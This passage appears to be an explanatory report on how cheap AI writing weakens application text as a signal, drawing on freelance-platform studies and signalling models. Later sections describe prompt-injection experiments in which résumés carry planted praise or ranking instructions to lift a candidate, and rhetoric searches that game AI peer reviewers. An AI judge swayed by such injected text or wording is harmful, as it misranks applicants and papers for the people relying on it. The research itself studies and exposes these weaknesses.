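Single crossing fails in this setting because a mediocre applicant who is good at gaming may get a high score more easily than an excellent applicant who is bad at it. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik count as gaming ability not only skill but also how much someone stands to gain and how willing they are to cheat.

For example, in the earlier case half of the applicants had a reach of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The employer needs a cut-off of 0.6 to judge the first group correctly and 0.8 to judge the second. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 removes mistakes in the second group but adds equally many in the first. The error rate therefore stays at 10%, half the difference in reach, and raising the ceiling doesn't lower it. At 0.6 all the mistakes are unqualified people who write well and get in, while at 0.8 they are all qualified people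 who write badly and are rejected.

Unequal costs and low costs are therefore separate problems, but low costs make unequal ones worse. If the cost of rewriting halves for everybody, the reaches double to 0.2 and 0.6 and the error rate doubles to 20%. The cut-off of 100.5 also fails if applicants value the job even slightly differently. Suppose half of them value it at 1 and the other half at 1.01, and they are alike in every other way. At k = 5 this causes errors on 0.1% of applicants. At k = 0.01 their reaches are 100 and 101, and the gap is as wide as the whole range of quality. The employer can judge one half correctly, but must then accept or reject the entire other half, which makes the error rate 25%. So a high enough cut-off is sure to work only if applicants are almost identical in everything except quality.

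If chatbots gave everyone a reach of 0.3, though, the employer could set the cut-off at 0.8 and make no mistakes. On these assumptions, it is worse for the employer if half of applicants use chatbots than if all of them do. When a share p of applicants have a reach of 0.3 and the rest are still at 0.1, the lowest possible error rate is 0.2 times p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That gives 7% when a third of applicants use chatbots, 10% when half do, and zero when everyone does.

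Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing the same action to more observers raises the stakes, which can make the action less informative to those who were already looking. Applicants have more reason to polish a résumé that thousands of employers can see on a platform than one they send to a single firm, so each employer on the platform may learn less from it.

### Does good writing have a ceiling?

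Under these models, an evaluator is likely to be unable to tell good applicants from bad ones by their text (pooling) if most applicants can reach the highest score, or if writing a better text no longer takes good applicants less effort than bad applicants.

The ceiling for style is probably low, because once a cover letter is clear, correct and fully relevant to the job advertisement, there isn't much left to improve. Many rating forms also have a top mark. An employer can avoid the top mark by asking for a ranking, but the judge then has to order equally good letters by whatever else differs, including accidents of phrasing.

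Applications will still differ partly in their facts, which limits the damage. Spence distinguishes signals, which applicants can alter, from "indices", which they can't. He adds that a characteristic can become an index in practice if applicants would lose more than they gain by changing it. His example is owning a house when applying for a loan. A work history that the employer can confirm is close to an index. If every résumé is equally polished, the employer can still learn from the work history but no longer from the polish. That loss is serious for entry-level jobs, where applicants have little work history, and much smaller when the employer is hiring a senior accountant.

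Applicants can inflate factual claims further than they can improve their style. An applicant who invents a 30% fall in late payments could as easily invent a 60% fall, as long as it was plausible. This doesn't make invented claims any more useful to an employer who can't check them.

### Do chatbots help weak writers more?

Qian and Yu mention evidence that AI helps weaker writers most. This could help or hurt the employer, depending on whether writing well is related to doing the job well. If good and bad bookkeepers are equally likely to write clumsily, then writing skill is just gaming ability, and evening it out makes scores more accurate. If better workers also write better applications, or take more trouble over them, then the same help removes the difference in effort that made the text a signal.

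The second description seems to fit at least one market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that more capable freelancers on a large job platform sent more closely tailored proposals before language models arrived, but that this pattern no longer held afterward.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models how AI can make applications either more or less informative. Applications are informative when producing a good one takes knowledge or effort that some people lack, so the effect of AI depends on how much it improves experts' applications compared with everyone else's. In experiments on hiring and start-up investing, giving applicants access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate, but in some settings it made them more accurate. One plausible reason for the improvement is that experts have more to tell a chatbot. A bookkeeper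 who has closed the accounts of two offices can ask it to state that clearly, while someone who hasn't must leave it out or lie.

The worked example so far assumes that chatbots make each step up easier from wherever an applicant starts. They may work more like a floor. Suppose any applicant can get a text worth 0.8 without effort, and that going higher is as hard as it would be without help, and too hard for anyone to fake. Everyone below 0.8 now pools at 0.8. An employer who wants the best 50% must either accept everyone, including the unqualified half, or accept only those above the pool and reject the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.8, who are 30% of the total. An employer who wants only the best 10% loses nothing. The firm that reads twenty of a few hundred applications is in that position, at least until better chatbots raise the floor.

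### Do false facts stay costly?

Kartik lists several reasons people may avoid lying. Falsifying evidence can take work, someone may check and impose a penalty, and many people dislike lying. Chatbots remove most of the work. They may also weaken the dislike, since it is easier to leave a flattering error in a chatbot's draft than to invent one. But a check is no less likely to expose the lie.

A claim that the employer checks also satisfies single crossing almost perfectly. Claiming to have a bookkeeping certificate is risky only for applicants who don't have one, because they could get caught, and that stays true however easy writing becomes.

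But the check also needs a penalty. Suppose a lie would secure a job worth 1 unless it is caught, the chance of getting caught is p, and a caught liar misses out on the job and also loses L. Lying is then worthwhile whenever 1 − p is greater than pL. With a 30% chance of getting caught, L has to be at least about 2.3 to deter the lie. If caught liars lose only a job they wouldn't have got anyway, L is zero, and lying is worthwhile even when the employer catches nine liars out of ten. A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere the next day, so L is often small. A researcher who fabricates results has much more to lose, but peer reviewers can seldom rerun the experiment, so p is small.

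Claims also differ in how hard they are to fake. The Kenyan phone experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured this by paying people to change particular habits. The 1,557 participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones. They changed their texting more than their calling, which cost more, and found simple measures, such as average call length, easier to change than complex ones, such as the variation in call length.

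Incoming calls are hard to fake because they need somebody else's cooperation. In a job application, the nearest equivalent is a reference that the employer collects directly from a former manager. The bookkeeper's own description of the same work is more like an outgoing text. If nobody will check it and an unqualified applicant can write it just as easily, it is the part of the application most likely to end up the same for everyone.

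## Evidence from job platforms where writing became cheap

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, such as fixing a website, and freelancers reply with a bid (their price) and a short written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the bid is valuable to them. In April 2023, the platform gave many of its freelancers a button that writes the proposal. The platform also records bids, clicks and ratings, so researchers can compare what proposals revealed about freelancers before and after they became easy to write.

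Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert gave a language model each proposal with its job post and asked it nine questions. Five were about fit with the job, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the post and understood the task. The other four were about general quality, such as relevant experience and correct English. The model answered each question with 0, 1 or 2. The five questions about fit counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same freelancer got zero on all five. The total runs from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores matched a person's at least as closely as two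 people's scores matched each other.

Their measure of effort is the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the application. It is crude, and it was missing or implausible for three applications in ten. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. The same freelancer's proposals tended to score higher when they took longer, as one would expect if tailoring takes work.

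Employers were willing to pay for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. General writing quality, scored separately, made no detectable difference. Freelancers with higher tailoring scores were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and much of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert controlled for effort. This fits Spence's model. A minute and a half of writing is little direct evidence that someone can code, but freelancers who made that effort tended to do the job well.

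| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Bid cut worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for 3 more points | 5 percentage points | none detectable |

All of these figures are observed. The last column covers March to July 2024, except for applications per job, which covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release.

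The score no longer predicted good work at all, but employers still gave it more than half of its old weight, perhaps because they were slow to learn. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become the same. Proposals from the platform's own tool averaged 11.9, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted five-star results about as well as before, but employers can't see it.

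A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this was due to the loss of the signal, because language models also changed how people write code, and probably which coding jobs employers outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore used a simulation.

### A simulated market without proposals

In their model, each freelancer has an ability, a, and a cost, c, which is the lowest pay they would accept. They choose a bid, b, and an effort, e, to maximise

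P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a)),

where P is the chance of winning the job. The last term is the cost of effort, which is lower for more able freelancers. More effort leads to a better proposal on average, though with some luck involved.

Nobody measured freelancers' ability, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it from pre-ChatGPT data. If a freelancer spent a long time on a proposal even though the extra time only slightly improved their chances, effort must have come easily to them, which the model treats as high ability. Employers' choices then imply that they would pay about $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher.

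The simulation removes proposals from this market and lets everyone bid again. Employers then hire freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers get worse work but pay less for it, and their gains rise by less than 1%. Freelancers' total gains from working on the platform fall by 4%. The combined gains of both groups fall by only 1%, partly because freelancers no longer spend effort on proposals and the less able ones tend to have lower costs.

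That last pattern also drives the result. Without proposals, employers choose more by price, and in this market the more able freelancers tend to want slightly more money (correlation 0.19). If they had been willing to work for less, employers choosing by price would have hired many of them anyway.

The direction of these changes is easier to believe than the percentages. The simulation makes proposals completely uninformative, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also leaves out the doubling in applications per job. The model implies that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired, probably because it omits the value of a first good review.

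### What employers relied on instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the launch of the platform's writing tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by the number of distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Only freelancers on certain paid memberships got the tool, and employers couldn't see who had it.

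This allowed a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among freelancers who got the tool with the change among those who didn't. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3. Freelancers who had tailored least before gained the most. Access seemed to raise the chance of a callback (here, a private message from the employer) by 5%, but that result didn't hold in checks that allowed for the two groups diverging for other reasons. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, and the analysis assumes that GPT-4's effects had levelled off by the launch.

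The 52% fall the study reports in the link between tailoring and callbacks is a before-and-after estimate for the whole market, not from this comparison, so GPT-4 or something else that spring may have contributed. The cause hardly matters to an employer, since GPT-4 and the platform's tool both make tailoring easy.

The link weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of those other proposals may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers also seem to have become suspicious of tailored proposals in general, which hurts freelancers who still write their own. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch reacted more strongly than those who hadn't (a 51% fall, compared with 29%).

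Meanwhile, a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, carried 22% more weight in callbacks, but its weight in job offers didn't change detectably. The shares of jobs that led to a hire and to finished work stayed the same, as did wages.

The market matched as many people as before, at least for the first five months, but it may not have matched the right people. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation, country and speed of application explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, relying more on reputation recovers little of what proposals used to reveal. (Ability here means only the kind that shows up in effort, and reputation may be a good guide to other qualities.) Relying on reputation also hurts newcomers, who have none. Freelancers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

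Freelancers submitted over three quarters of the proposals written with the tool within a minute of clicking on it. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher; the average chance was 0.44%. This may only be because people edit more when a job suits them. But Galdin and Silbert found that proposals from the tool scored lower on tailoring when freelancers spent longer on them, so perhaps good edits add something that neither study's measure of tailoring captures.

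### An experiment where expertise was known

Cowgill and colleagues recruited people whose work experience they knew, so they didn't have to infer ability. In 2023, 343 people wrote pitches either for jobs in data science and consulting or for start-ups in retail and education. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available for a rewrite. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing in the field, estimated how likely the writer was to have worked in it. These evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help.

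The rewritten pitches got slightly better ratings and were more alike. On average, evaluators estimated that 45% of the writers were experts with or without ChatGPT, but they were less sure who the experts were with the rewritten pitches. They also said they would pay about $2 more for a further check, such as a background investigation.

The reported 4% to 9% loss of accuracy comes from two different measures. The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty. The 9% is a rise in their squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to the most accurate judgements. Evaluators were confidently right about 22% of the pitches written without ChatGPT and 19% of those written with it. In ordinary units, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have produced an error of 0.25. Evaluators did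 worse than that even without ChatGPT, which suggests that they read too much into pitches that revealed little.

Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, ChatGPT improved the experts' pitches more than the non-experts', and evaluators' errors on the logarithmic scale fell. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who knows a field also knows enough of its English vocabulary to direct the chatbot and notice its mistakes.

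### The clarity view and the signalling view

The best evidence that writing help can be harmless comes from an experiment run before ChatGPT was released. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who signed up to an online job market in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got a tool that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their profile, which serves as a résumé. They were 8% more likely to be hired in their first month, although they didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay. Employers' private ratings afterwards were about the same for both groups, averaging 8.84 out of 10 for those with the tool and 8.835 for the others.

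van Inwegen and colleagues use this to compare two explanations of why employers prefer well-written résumés. In the "clarity view", good writing helps an employer understand the facts, and so judge the applicant correctly. In the "signalling view", the writing is itself evidence of ability. Both predict that help with writing gets people hired. But if good writing is a signal, help should also lead employers to hire people who turn out worse than expected, and their ratings should fall. The ratings didn't fall, so van Inwegen and colleagues favour the clarity view.

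The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. An 8% rise in hiring means only about 7% of the hires in the group with the tool were extra. If employers had rated each of those a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is within the study's margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more optimistic, and estimate an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference in quality among the extra hires. The hired freelancers with the tool also earned about 8% more per hour, which strengthens the evidence from the ratings because employers who pay more should be easier to disappoint.

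Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge a third explanation, that employers may be wrong to care about spelling. Correcting spelling would then get more people hired and leave the ratings unchanged, as in the clarity view.

The results from Freelancer.com are compatible with the 2021 experiment because the two tools gave very different help. The 2021 tool corrected existing text and raised the share of correctly spelled words by only about a tenth of a percentage point, although it reduced some other mistakes more. It didn't read the job post or write anything tailored to it. Only half of one month's newcomers had it, so employers had no reason to change how they read résumés. The Freelancer.com tool wrote the tailored text that used to show effort, and did so for a large part of the market. The applicants' first language is a less likely explanation for the different results. Over 80% of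 the people in the 2021 experiment lived in countries where English isn't the native language, but freelancers from India and Pakistan also did much of the work for Freelancer.com's employers.

Both views can be right about different edits, the clarity view about clarifying and the signalling view about automatic tailoring.

To separate the two views properly, researchers would need to measure the ability of all applicants, including those nobody hires, with something such as a skills test that employers don't see. They could then give writing help to a random selection of applicants. If the clarity view is right, help should mostly benefit good applicants, and employers should choose better. If the signalling view is right, help should mostly benefit weak applicants, and employers should choose worse. If employers are just prejudiced against spelling mistakes, good and weak applicants should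 benefit about equally. The share of applicants with help would also have to differ between otherwise similar markets for long enough that employers could adjust. None of the four studies does all of this, though Cowgill and colleagues come closest to measuring the ability of all applicants.

### People read these applications

Most of the readers in these studies were human employers or people playing the role of employers. Freelancer.com uses software to rank applications, but it ranks them mainly by reputation and does not use the text of the proposals.

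Some of the findings should hold whoever reads the text. If tailoring no longer predicts good work, it is useless to a language-model judge too. But employers began to discount tailoring on their own within a month of the tool's launch, and a judge that works from a fixed prompt won't adjust in this way. It may also favor wording that people don't care about.

Galdin and Silbert scored proposals with a language model, and their results show how an AI evaluator could mislead an employer. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, while all proposals in the same months averaged 7.5. An employer who had ranked applicants by that score in 2024 would have put mostly the tool's work at the top and learned almost nothing about who would do the job well. The employer could change the prompt, but would first have to notice the problem, which requires records of how earlier hires performed.

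## How far wording moves a language-model judge

In the worked example, the employer's mistakes depend on how far applicants can raise their scores, and most of all on how much this differs between applicants. The Freelancer.com data can't isolate the effect of wording, because freelancers also differ in ability. Researchers can isolate it in an experiment by writing up the same applicant or paper in several ways, giving each version to a language-model judge and comparing the scores.

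### Résumé summaries by people and by models

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in common use. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had nine models write replacements of ordinary length from the rest of the document. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries, the person's and its own, without seeing a job advertisement or the rest of the résumé.

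The five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones, after controls for length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it picked its own summary about 91 times in 100. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own work.

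The controls matter because a model may write better summaries than most people do. Measurable features don't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare 30 pairs each. The three models they checked this way consistently picked their own summaries, even in pairs where people preferred the human one.

The judges seem mostly to have favoured AI writing in general, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name for most of this effect. The gaps were much smaller when a judge compared its own summary with another model's. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When Xu and colleagues used people's judgements to control for quality, none of these gaps was statistically significant. Whether the bookkeeper uses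 a chatbot therefore probably matters more than which one.

The forced choice can also make the preference look stronger than it is. A judge that rates one kind of summary slightly higher in every pair will pick it every time. The 91% figure therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it would outweigh a real difference between two candidates.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates entered each pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge chose four of the ten résumés, again with little besides wording to base its choice on. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative difference, the AI versions got about 2.5 of the four places and the human versions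 1.5. The gap would be wider if it is a difference in percentage points, which the study also describes as "more likely".

Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Letting each judge vote alongside two very small models cut it to between 23 and 30 points. Much of that second improvement would occur even if the small models voted at random, because two random votes would halve any gap, including the gap between a good applicant and a bad one. An employer would therefore need to check that such a panel can still recognise the better applicant.

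### Newer judges, with the CV in view

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models in a more realistic setting. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates, half of them a good fit and half a moderate fit. Nine of the eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

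When the judges saw only the letter, the choice of writer changed the score by up to about one point. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points higher than the average letter for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 lower. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12. The judges favored their own letters by at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own at all. By comparison, good candidates scored 2.25 points above moderate ones on their CVs alone.

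Wording therefore mattered mainly for candidates who were already closely matched. In the worst pairing of writers, about 1.8 out of 25 good candidates lost their place ahead of weaker ones because of the choice of model alone.

These results don't prove that newer judges have lost the bias Xu and colleagues found. Models wrote every letter in the experiment, so it didn't compare human and AI writing, where the big gaps were. Showing the CV also didn't help with every judge, since DeepSeek V3.2 ranked the writers more unequally with the CV than without it.

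Pagan and colleagues trace the judges' preferences largely to measurable features of the letters, such as readability and how closely they match the job advertisement. After accounting for these, they found little evidence that judges favour any other "fingerprint" in the text. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that models recognise their own text. If ordinary features explain the preference, much of it may remain even when a judge is told to ignore who wrote the text.

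Rewriting can also change how a judge ranks applicants when every résumé is rewritten in the same way. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations. They produced each résumé in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose and a version with layout errors like those caused by file conversion. A program discarded any version that changed the facts. Six small open models then scored every résumé separately. When both candidates in a pair moved from bullet points to the same new form, the judge's verdict on the pair changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. The most accurate judge, Llama-3.1-8B, put the better candidate first in 78% of pairs, but its verdict still changed in 30%.

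Those percentages overstate the harm. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a change for them. Some changes also corrected mistakes. But the instability is a problem for Liu, Garg and Borgs's result that applicants keep their original order when they can all raise their scores equally easily. The result assumes that the same rewriting helps everyone about equally, and with these judges it didn't. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so a current commercial model may well be more stable.

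### Papers with only the presentation changed

Peer reviewers also judge the writing, so it is harder to say when a higher score is a mistake. Three studies therefore tried to hold the science fixed. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha et al., 2026) had an AI agent reframe preprints without changing their experiments, figures, equations or results. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) changed one aspect of the presentation at a time, in both directions. For example, each paper got one version that played up its novelty and one that played it down.

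The table compares them with the cosmetic edits that Hatzel and colleagues tried.

| Study | Papers | AI reviewers | Drafting | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | over 500 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | up to 8 rounds, keeping only drafts that do better | +1.21 out of 10 on average; 75% of papers gain at least 1 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rejected by conferences | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | usually 20 drafts per method, keeping the best | significant rise for about 38%, averaging +1.31 (Gemini) or +0.88 (GPT) |
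| Li, Wang and colleagues | 120 | five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | one rewrite | +0.16 on average for bolder versions, −0.14 for more modest ones |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | Qwen3.6-35B | 10 rounds, without keeping the best | 36% rise, 22% fall |

The gains are largest when the author gets AI reviews of several drafts and keeps the one that scores best. Yang and colleagues compared their search method with simpler ones on some of the same papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewer, a single rewrite gained 0.33 points and the full search gained 1.53. An agent that kept revising the paper without trying to game the reviewer gained 0.90.

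Some of the score gains found by searching for better wording are due to luck. When four open models reviewed the same papers three times each, Hatzel and colleagues found that the three scores weren't all the same for about 40% of papers. Over ten rounds of reviews of unedited papers, 27% ended with a higher score than they started with and 28% with a lower one. Edited papers had a 36% chance of a rise and a 22% chance of a fall, which is a small effect against that baseline. Letting the editing model invent evidence didn't help, perhaps because it seldom did so. It mostly added to the description of the methods.

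Li, Zhang and colleagues guarded against luck by comparing eight reviews of the new abstract with eight of the old one and counting only statistically significant rises. They tried three ways of rewriting: keeping the meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating. If none had an effect, each would still succeed on up to 5% of papers, and at least one of the three would succeed on up to about 14%. The 38% they found is well above that. Their average gains cover only the successes, so the average over all 80 papers must be lower. On 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, one of the three methods succeeded on 20% when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer. With GPT 5.4 Mini it succeeded on 5%, which is one paper and could easily be chance.

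The search took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. An abstract tuned to one model often raised another model's score too. This happened on fewer papers, but the gains were about as large. For one paper on which the original search had failed, a search with about 17 times the budget found an abstract that raised the score by roughly a point and a half.

These gains are hard to explain as a fair reward for clearer writing. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. Yang and colleagues describe a paper that an AI reviewer criticised for using only two datasets. After the rewrite, the reviewer counted the same two datasets as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6. Hatzel and colleagues say the best test would be to have people review both versions as well.

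The evidence in a paper still limits how high its score can go. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 needed for a weak accept. Playing up strengths worked in 86% of rounds, but trying to talk the reviewer out of its criticisms made those criticisms harsher in 32%.

Weak papers seem to gain the most. Li, Zhang and colleagues succeeded with more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but with fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high ones to fall. Part of this must be regression to the mean, since a paper with an unluckily low first score usually scores higher the second time. If the rest is real, worse papers' scores are easier to raise than better papers' scores, which is the reverse of single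 crossing.

In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, a stricter prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but rewriting still moved them about as much as before. In the terms of the basic game, the prompt raised the cut-off but didn't change applicants' reach.

The choice of edit, reviewer and writing tool mattered more. Emphasising the favourable comparisons in a paper's results raised scores by 0.29 points on average, the most of any single edit, and by 0.93 in one combination of models. Toning a paper down lowered its score by about a third of a point when Claude Sonnet 5 was the reviewer but not when GPT-5.5 was. When Li, Wang and colleagues made all six kinds of edit at once, scores rose substantially if Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and hardly at all if GPT-5.5 did. Two authors who both use a leading model can therefore gain different amounts from rewriting. Stronger models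 came out in the autumn of 2026, and it is not yet known whether their judgments depend less on wording.

### When the number of places is fixed

These experiments mostly test what happens when one text improves and its rivals stay the same. But when places are limited, an applicant who moves up the ranking pushes another applicant down.

Baxi and colleagues tested this with prompt injection. They had two models rank pools of ten résumés for an IT support job, all with five years of experience. They added a short passage to one or more of the résumés that either praised the candidate or instructed the model how to rank them. When only one résumé had the passage, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked it about four places higher for either kind of passage. GPT-4o-mini ranked it 0.6 places higher with praise and 2.4 places higher with an instruction. Under DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank as more résumés carried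 the passage and was close to zero once about 80% did.

A gain of four ranks is nearly the maximum. Among ten equally strong résumés, the average rank is 5.5, so one that always came first would gain 4.5 ranks.

The fall towards zero does not mean that the judge became harder to fool. Suppose the passage works perfectly, so that every résumé with it ranks above every résumé without it. The average changes in rank are then:

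| Résumés with the passage | Gain for each of them | Loss for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

When all ten applicants add the passage, none gains an advantage, even though the judge is as easy to fool as before, and each has spent whatever time and taken whatever risk it required. Each applicant's incentive to add it is still as strong as ever. If eight of the other nine use it, an applicant who doesn't has an average rank of 9.5, and one who does has an average rank of 5. The difference is 4.5 ranks however many others use it.

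Prompt injection can carry considerable risk, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found so few résumés with instructions to the model. The few applicants who include such instructions face almost no competition from one another. Restyling doesn't carry that risk, so it is more likely to spread until nobody gains from it.

Baxi and colleagues also tested a mixed pool, in which five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Under DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker candidate rose 3.0 ranks when it alone used praise and 6.5 when it alone used an instruction. If the judge normally ranks by experience, the weaker five have an average rank of 8, so a rise of 6.5 would put the candidate ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates "occasionally" outranked stronger ones, which seems too mild a description of that result. Under GPT-4o-mini,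 an instruction raised a weaker candidate 2.6 ranks, and praise produced no gain.

The experiment covers one job, two models and two short passages. Its only measure of quality is years of experience, and every candidate meets the minimum for the job. Real applicants differ in many more ways, which could make an added passage matter less. Baxi and colleagues also didn't measure what the other applicants lost, or model a human check on the shortlist.

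### Authors who polish and reviewers who shirk

Economists call this kind of contest a rat race. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models one in which a journal accepts a fixed share of papers, K, and publication is worth V to an author. Authors choose how much to polish, a, before they know how good their paper is. In the numerical version, polishing costs κa²/2. Each author gains by polishing more than the others, so they all polish by the same amount and everyone's chance of acceptance is still K. Each author's expected payoff is KV − κa²/2.

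In Hakobyan's example, V is 1 and K is 0.3, so authors would average 0.30 if nobody polished. With polishing, they average 0.29 when each paper has one reviewer and 0.19 when it has twenty. More reviewers make the scores more precise, so an author gains more by polishing.

Lower costs don't help the authors in this model. If r is the marginal value of polish to an author, each author polishes until the marginal cost, κa, equals r, and spends r²/(2κ). Halving κ doubles total spending. If κ falls far enough, some authors would do better not to polish at all, and this equilibrium breaks down. The experiment with the larger search budget suggests how authors might keep spending when each draft costs only cents.

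In Hakobyan's model, reviewers can decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. While AI-written reports are too implausible to be worth submitting, only conscientious reviewers accept, and they all read the paper. Once the reports become plausible enough, everyone accepts, and in the numerical example the share of accepting reviewers who read the paper drops from 100% to 12.5%. The editor gets less information even though more reviewers accept.

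Authors are better off because reviewers who don't read the papers don't reward polish, which slows the rat race. Hakobyan concludes that editors should accept fewer papers before this point and more after it, while screening out AI-written reports. Screening speeds the rat race up again, and the higher acceptance rate compensates authors for that. This advice depends on a rule that reforms must not leave authors worse off. Hakobyan also assumes that screening doesn't make any reviewer work harder.

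The assumption that an AI-written report is pure noise is more doubtful. In the peer-review experiments, AI reviewers responded to presentation, sometimes strongly. If their reports reward polish as much as careful human reviews do, authors have no reason to polish less when reviewers shirk, and may even polish more. The argument for a higher acceptance rate is then much weaker.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, assume that superficial reviewing does reward work written for it. Their authors either aim for acceptance or do exploratory research, which costs more. Their reviewers either check carefully or rely on cheap signs of quality. Whichever practice pays better spreads. In their example, acceptance is worth 1, and authors get the following, net of the cost of the research:

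| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors aim for acceptance, because those authors add to reviewers' workload. The community settles into one of two stable outcomes, either exploratory research with careful review or acceptance-seeking with superficial review, depending on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts.

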